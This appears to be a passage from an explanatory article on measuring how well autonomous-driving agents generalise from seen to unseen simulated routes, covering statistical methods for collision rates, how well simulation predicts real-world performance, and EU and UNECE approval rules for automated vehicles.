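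Even the choice of checkpoint can depend on chance. CARLA doesn't reproduce a drive exactly, and when Klingner and colleagues repeated one validation on the same 22 short routes with a different random seed, they picked a different checkpoint. It scored 20.5 on the test, while their first choice scored 26.7.

All these validation routes were in towns the agent had trained in, although the test town was new. Validating in a town that is also absent from training would match the test better, but it would require one more town.

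The CARLA Leaderboard's hidden routes make it hard to tune an agent to the test. But Koran and colleagues report that the Leaderboard's test server is inactive, so they used the public routes in Town 13 instead. Anyone can run those routes repeatedly, so it is hard to know whether a published score comes from a first attempt.

### Matching the routes

Common CARLA test sets differ in route length. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, routes average 150 metres in Bench2Drive, about 1.5 kilometres in Longest6 v2 and 12.4 kilometres in the official validation set. At a constant 0.2 failures per kilometre, an agent would succeed on about 97% of 150-metre routes, 74% of 1.5-kilometre routes and 8% of 12.4-kilometre routes, so seen and unseen routes should come from the same set.

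Traffic density, weather, speed limits and the number of junctions per kilometre should match too. Comparing these by distance or time is safer than counting routes. Kieto balanced the recordings between left turns, right turns and driving straight on, but 89% of the training data still showed straight driving, because most of each recording covers the drive to and from the junction.

If a new town has no streets that match the old ones, researchers can run a rule-based driver, such as CARLA's autopilot, on both sets of routes to see how much harder the new set is.

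The stopping rule must be the same for both sets, and researchers should fix it before the first run. They should also divide failures by the distance the agent actually drove. Koran and colleagues tested TF++ on 20 routes totalling about 250 kilometres, but it drove only 98 kilometres on average, with 1.65 collisions per kilometre. Dividing the same collisions by the planned distance would give 0.65. The same paper also gives vehicle and pedestrian collision rates for TF++ in Town 13 that add up to 1.83, which is already more than 1.65. The two figures may come from different runs, so researchers should publish the number of collisions and the distance for each set of runs.

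### Hours without a collision

Kieto's imitation agent drove for hours on training routes and held-out routes without a collision or human help. It was alone on the road, so it could only have hit static objects. Kieto kept no log of the routes, distances or failures, and calls the result an observation rather than a measurement.

Kieto also saw the agent leave its lane or the road in some runs and steer back. An agent can therefore have zero collisions and still have an out-of-bound rate above zero, but nobody can calculate that rate without a log. Kieto proposes a proper test, which has not yet been run. It would use fixed routes and several random seeds, and count collisions and off-road events per kilometre in both familiar and unseen towns.

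A log would also show how much the lack of collisions proves. If an agent collides with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without a collision | Upper bound on the collision rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
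| 3,000 | 0.1 |

An agent that completes 25 runs without a collision could still collide in one run out of nine. For larger numbers of collision-free runs, n, the upper bound on the collision rate is about 3/n per run. Similarly, after L kilometres without a collision, the upper bound is about 3/L per kilometre. If Kieto had logged three collision-free hours at 29 km/h, the speed set for the program that drove the training routes, the agent would have covered 87 kilometres. That would rule out a rate above about one collision every 29 kilometres, assuming that the roads were a fair sample.

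### Two collisions against six

If agent A collides in 2 of 100 independent runs and agent B in 6 of 100, the evidence that B is more dangerous is weak, even though its collision rate is three times as high. If the two agents were equally safe and the eight collisions fell at random among the 200 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they claim a difference.

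The Wilson interval shows the uncertainty in each rate. For an observed rate p̂ in n runs, it runs between:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this is a 95% interval, which runs from 0.6% to 7.0% for agent A and from 2.8% to 12.5% for agent B. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would put the lower end for agent A below zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 2% and 6%, researchers would need roughly 400 independent runs per agent.

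If both agents drive the same routes, a paired test can remove some of the noise. McNemar's test ignores the routes where both agents collided or neither did, and compares the split among the rest with fair coin tosses. In the best case for agent A, both its collisions were on routes where B also collided. That leaves four routes where only B collided. Four fair tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time, so even this case doesn't establish a difference. Getting below 5% would take at least six routes where only one agent collided, and it would have to be the same agent each time.

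Driving scores need a different paired test. Koran and colleagues gave TF++ an extra input that warned of collisions, and its average driving score on the 20 Town 13 routes rose from 4.44 to 5.07. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the routes by how much the score changed and adds up the ranks of those that improved. The rank sum was 162 out of a possible 210, and a sum at least that high would occur only 1.6% of the time if the extra input had no effect. The published test doesn't cover the collision rate, which fell only from 1.65 to 1.61 per kilometre.

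A paired test suits a comparison of two agents on the same routes. Seen and unseen routes are usually different roads, so measuring a generalisation gap requires an unpaired test unless the routes have been built in matching pairs, as in Fail2Drive.

### Repeated runs of the same route

All these calculations assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one route aren't independent. An agent that can't handle a particular bend may fail there every time. Suppose an agent drives 25 routes 12 times each, 300 runs in all, without a collision. If the repeats were independent, the upper bound on its collision rate would be 1%. If every repeat of a route would end the same way, there are only 25 separate results and the bound is 11%. The actual bound is somewhere between these two figures.

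When there are collisions, researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole routes, a method called the cluster bootstrap. For 25 routes with four runs each, it works as follows:

1. Draw 25 routes at random from the 25, allowing the same route to come up more than once.
2. Include all four runs of each route drawn, and calculate the collision rate.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

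If the 100 runs had six collisions, each on a different route, the interval would be 2% to 10%. If two routes had three collisions each, it would be 0% to 15%, because the result depends heavily on whether those two routes are drawn. A lower end of 0% can't be right, since the agent did collide, so the method is crude when few routes have failures. With no collisions at all, every resample gives zero, and the upper bound above works better.

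Routes in the same town share features, so an agent's results on 300 routes in one new town are weak evidence of how it will perform in another, as the RL agent's uneven results in *CORAL* showed.

Scores also vary between training runs. The driving score of 22 that Jaeger and colleagues reported for the RL agent Roach is an average over five training seeds, with a standard deviation of 14 between them. Repeated runs of a single trained policy would not have shown this variation. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving* asks for at least three evaluations of each agent, and reports that stable results on the routes in Towns 2 and 5 required three training seeds with three evaluations each. *MeanFuser* (2026) lists Longest6 scores for three earlier imitation agents with standard deviations of 2.4 to 5.7 points, so a lead of two or three points in average score there may be luck.

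When time is limited, adding routes and training seeds is usually more useful than repeating the same few routes.

### An example results table

The invented results below are for an RL agent trained in four towns. Its researchers used a fifth town to choose the checkpoint. They then ran the agent once on each of 300 training routes, with new traffic, and once on each of 300 routes in a sixth town. Both sets had the same weather and traffic density, and their routes averaged 1 kilometre. Each episode ended at the first collision, departure from the drivable area or timeout.

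The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals, and those for the gap combine the two intervals by Newcombe's method. All of these ranges reflect variation between routes, but not between towns or training runs, so the last row gives the success rates from two more training seeds. In this example, leaving the road accounts for more of the drop in success than collisions do, and the change in timeouts could easily be due to chance.

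| Measure | Seen routes | Unseen routes | Gap (seen − unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 300 | 300 | |
| Distance driven (km) | 288 | 267 | |
| Success | 276, or 92.0% (88.4 to 94.6) | 234, or 78.0% (73.0 to 82.3) | +14.0 points (8.4 to 19.6) |
| Collision | 9, or 3.0% (1.6 to 5.6) | 24, or 8.0% (5.4 to 11.6) | −5.0 points (−8.9 to −1.3) |
| Left the drivable area | 6, or 2.0% (0.9 to 4.3) | 30, or 10.0% (7.1 to 13.9) | −8.0 points (−12.1 to −4.3) |
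| Timeout | 9, or 3.0% (1.6 to 5.6) | 12, or 4.0% (2.3 to 6.9) | −1.0 point (−4.2 to +2.1) |
| Collisions per km | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Departures from the drivable area per km | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Success with two other training seeds | 90.3% and 93.0% | 71.3% and 81.7% | +19.0 and +11.3 points |

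## What does a good result on unseen simulated routes say about real roads?

A real taxi or delivery robot will meet streets, roadworks and badly parked vans that nobody listed in advance, so its score on practised routes is a poor guide to how it will do. Even a shuttle that drives one fixed route meets new traffic and new obstacles along it. A held-out test is closer to the real job, but it still takes place on the simulator's roads, with simulated sensors and simulated drivers. For any measure M, the drop from practice to the street has two parts:

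M(seen, simulated) − M(real) = [M(seen, simulated) − M(unseen, simulated)] + [M(unseen, simulated) − M(real)]

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, and the second is the gap between simulation and reality. The second can be large even when the first is small. If a simulator gives every road the same tyre grip, an agent could drive equally well in ten unseen simulated towns and still skid on wet cobbles on a real road. Measuring the second gap takes a real vehicle, which is probably why so few researchers have done it.

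### Nine agents in one scanned room

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested how well scores in the Habitat simulator predict the performance of a real indoor robot. They trained nine RL agents for 500 million steps each in scans of 72 real buildings, using a version of PPO that runs on many processors. The agents differed in their sensors, in the random error the simulator added to their movements, and in whether they could slide along walls during training.

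Each agent then drove a small wheeled robot through a 6.5-by-10-metre room it had never trained in. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in three ways and scanned each arrangement so they could repeat the routes in a simulated copy. The nine agents made three attempts at each of five routes per arrangement, completing 405 real episodes and 405 simulated ones. The real episodes took about 40 hours.

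To compare the two sets, Kadian and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the agents' simulated scores sᵢ and real scores rᵢ:

correlation = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here s̄ and r̄ are the averages over the nine agents. A value of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

With the settings of a public 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost every agent succeeded in nearly every simulated episode, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. Much of the mismatch came from sliding, the same setting that inflated success rates in VLN-SAFE. It lets a simulated agent slide along a wall it hits, while the real robot stops. Switching sliding off in the simulated test raised the correlation to 0.844, with no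 change to the agents.

They also used a score called SPL, which is zero for a failed episode and otherwise the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. Its correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875. The table shows each agent's average SPL in the room and in its simulated copy.

| Sensor | Movement error in training | Sliding in training | Real robot | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off |
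|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | half | off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth camera | full | off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth estimated from colour image | half | off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Depth estimated from colour image | full | off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour camera | half | off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour camera | full | off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Depth camera | none | on | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
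| Depth estimated from colour image | none | on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour camera | none | on | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Nine agents make 36 pairs. The simulator put 9 of those pairs in the wrong order with sliding on and 5 with sliding off. The agent that did best on the robot also came first in simulation with either setting, but it led by only 0.01 with sliding on.

The three agents trained with sliding fell from an average of 0.77 in simulation to 0.61 on the robot, while the other six fell from 0.63 to 0.55. The three lost more but still scored slightly higher on the robot. The comparison shows that sliding in the simulated test inflated their scores, but it can't show whether sliding in training did any harm, because these agents had also trained without movement error.

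The figure of 0.844 is probably a little too high. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of movement error, and chose the best one using the same nine agents and the same room. They didn't check it on new agents. With only nine agents, a 95% interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, even ignoring the tuning.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the simulated scores are accurate. If every robot succeeded half as often as its simulated copy, the correlation would still be 1. Such a correlation is enough for choosing between two agents, but a safety decision depends on how often the chosen agent will actually fail. In this room, the average simulated SPL was 0.10 too high with sliding on and 0.05 too low with it off. The comparison covers success and path length, but not collisions.

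Small differences between a real place and its simulated copy can greatly weaken the correlation between simulated and real performance. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles in the scanned room's 3D model, the correlation fell by 23%. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) applies the same measure to robots that handle objects, with policies trained on recorded real demonstrations. On a standard set of simulated tasks, the correlation was −0.475, so better simulated scores tended to go with worse real ones. In simulations built to match the real set-up, it was 0.895.

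### Evidence from cars

The closest match for driving is *Sim2Val* (2025), which used on-road tests of a policy that drives a real car from its sensor data. For each selected event, such as a junction, bend or stop, the study replayed two seconds of the recording in a simulator and then let the policy drive for eight more. It found a high correlation between the simulated and real figures for how well the car kept to the middle of its lane and how far it was from the nearest other road user at the end.

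This is a different kind of correlation from the one in Habitat. It compares events for a single policy, so it shows whether the simulator can tell which situations that policy handles badly. The correlation can then make a small number of real tests more informative, through a statistical technique called control variates:

estimate = (real average) − β · (simulated average for the same events − simulated average for many more events)

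If the car happens to meet unusually easy junctions on the road, the policy will also score better on the simulated copies of those junctions than on the larger simulated set. The formula uses this difference to correct the real average, and the factor β sets the size of the correction. With the best β and unlimited simulated events, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores on the same events. At ρ = 0.9, 100 real events then give about as precise an estimate as 526 would without the simulator.

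A simulator that is consistently too optimistic can still be used, because that error cancels when one simulated average is subtracted from the other. But the extra events have to come from the same mix of situations as the real ones, and there have to be enough real events to estimate ρ. Collecting enough is easy for lane position, which varies on every drive, but much harder for collisions, since a few hundred real events may well include none.

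None of these studies compares an agent's collision rate or out-of-bound rate in simulation with its rate on the same real roads, so the link between the simulated and real rates is still mostly an assumption.

### Can recordings replace the simulator?

Offline tests use camera images recorded on real streets, but the policy's choices never change what it observes next. Researchers give the policy each recorded image and measure how far its output is from what the recorded driver did.

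Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, checked how well such errors predict closed-loop driving by comparing 82 imitation-trained models on the 36 Longest6 routes in CARLA. The 82 models aren't independent, because many were versions of the same networks, saved at different points in training or run with parts randomly switched off.

In 2018, Codevilla's team proposed two offline measures because both tracked success rates well in CARLA's Town 2. On the longer routes, their correlations with the driving score were only 0.22 and 0.56, so a measure that works in one simple town can evidently fail elsewhere. The NAVSIM score also predicted driving less well in CARLA than in nuPlan.

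Aich and colleagues got a correlation of 0.69 by giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain. They ran each model several times on the same image, with different parts of the network switched off each time, and used the spread of its outputs as the weight. The idea is that an error at a confusing junction is more likely to cause a crash than one on an empty straight road.

They repeated the comparison with small real vehicles, including a remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza with uneven ground. The weighted error best predicted the driving score in short indoor scenarios, but a plain average of steering and throttle errors predicted it better on the longer outdoor routes. These tests link offline errors to driving within each setting, but don't measure whether a model that drives well in CARLA also drives well outside it. Offline errors are probably an even worse guide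 for RL agents, since an agent that never learned to copy people can drive well and still differ from the recording at every step.

*Towards closing the generalization gap in autonomous driving* (2024), also from Boston University, uses large pretrained vision models to turn camera images into a more abstract form, so that a policy trained in simulation can be assessed on real-world data.

### Rejecting an agent and approving one

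On a cautious reading, a simulated result only shows which agents are fit to test in a real car, and an agent that keeps leaving the road in simulation is not. A more ambitious reading counts a pass as evidence of safety, provided that someone has validated the simulator against reality.

Bayes' rule shows why the second reading needs more support:

odds of safe after a pass = odds of safe before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

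In a hypothetical pool of agents, half are safe enough for real roads. The simulator passes 95% of the safe agents but also 60% of the unsafe ones, perhaps because it has no cyclists. An agent that fails has an 89% chance of being unsafe, but an agent that passes has only a 61% chance of being safe, up from 50% before the test. If a better simulator still passed 95% of the safe agents but only 5% of the unsafe ones, an agent that passed would have a 95% chance of being safe.

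These numbers are invented. In practice, P(pass | unsafe) is the hard one to estimate, and running more simulated routes doesn't measure it. Thousands of collision-free runs can put a tight limit on the collision rate in the simulator, but if the simulator has no cyclists, those runs give no evidence about how the agent behaves around them. To estimate P(pass | unsafe), researchers have to test agents of varying quality, including some bad ones, both in simulation and in the real world, as Kadian and colleagues did. For cars, that means testing agents that may be unsafe on a closed track.

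Using a simulated test to filter agents can also fail. In the room experiment, a pass mark of 0.40 with sliding off would have rejected the agent that scored 0.53 on the real robot and passed one that scored 0.44 there. With sliding on, a pass mark based on success rate would have let almost every agent through.

Xu, Liu and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation* that the choice of measure matters as well. They trained RL agents to drive a simulated wheeled robot with lidar through short courses packed with obstacles. Agents trained on 5 courses succeeded on 43% of the 50 held-out courses, and agents trained on 250 succeeded on 74%. The gap in success rate between training and test courses shrank from about 56 points with 5 training courses to 15 with 100, and barely changed after that. Even without a physical test, a robot that still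 fails a quarter of simulated courses with nothing moving in them is clearly not ready for a busy warehouse.

Xu and colleagues also compared three drivers on the held-out courses:

| Driver | Success (%) | Average length of a failed run (s) | Average length of a successful run (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, trained on 50 courses | 65 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| RL with a limit on collisions in training | 74 | 16.2 | 8.6 |
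| Conventional planner | 43 | 88.6 | 38.5 |

A filter based on success rate would reject the conventional planner first. But its failed runs lasted far longer, which suggests it often got stuck rather than crashed, and Xu and colleagues consider it the safest of the three. They ran all these tests in simulation, so the ranking on a real robot is unknown.

### What regulators accept

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, as well as automated valet parking. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence for approval, particularly for situations that are difficult to stage on a track or a real road. But approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and simulation can't replace the required physical tests.

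The approval authority has to carry out or witness those tests, so far as they apply to the vehicle's declared operating conditions. Several match failures described earlier:

- The vehicle must stay in its lane at different speeds and on different curves, in a test of at least five minutes.
- It must cope with T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts on the road.
- It must avoid hitting pedestrians, cyclists and stationary vehicles, and must handle a lane that is partly or fully blocked.

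The listed scenarios are a minimum, and the authority can request more. It also chooses the combinations of test values, such as speed, lane curvature and obstacle position. These choices can work like held-out routes if the manufacturer doesn't know them in advance, though the test provisions don't specify whether it will. For untested conditions, the manufacturer has to convince the authority that the vehicle stays under safe control.

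A manufacturer that relies on simulated results must also show that the simulator is credible. The manufacturer has to compare simulated outcomes with physical tests, identify the inputs that affect the results most and estimate the remaining uncertainty, adding safety margins where necessary. Approval covers only the uses that this assessment supports. If the simulator involves chance, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly, which Klingner and colleagues couldn't do in CARLA.

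The regulation sets no minimum correlation between simulated and real results. The threshold comes from the analysis of each simulator, and the manufacturer must justify the tolerance for the purpose of the test. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests to check the simulator.

The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), kept these testing and simulation rules and added tests for valet parking. In one, testers place a small object in the vehicle's path, just behind a curve or at the end of a ramp. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria for these tests, and manufacturers must run any extra scenario it requests within the declared operating conditions.

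After approval, manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay. Every year, they must also use figures per hour or per kilometre to show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before launch. Those reports could eventually provide the comparison of simulated and real collision rates that published research lacks.

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It isn't yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries party to the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

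Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A companion set of global technical rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing.
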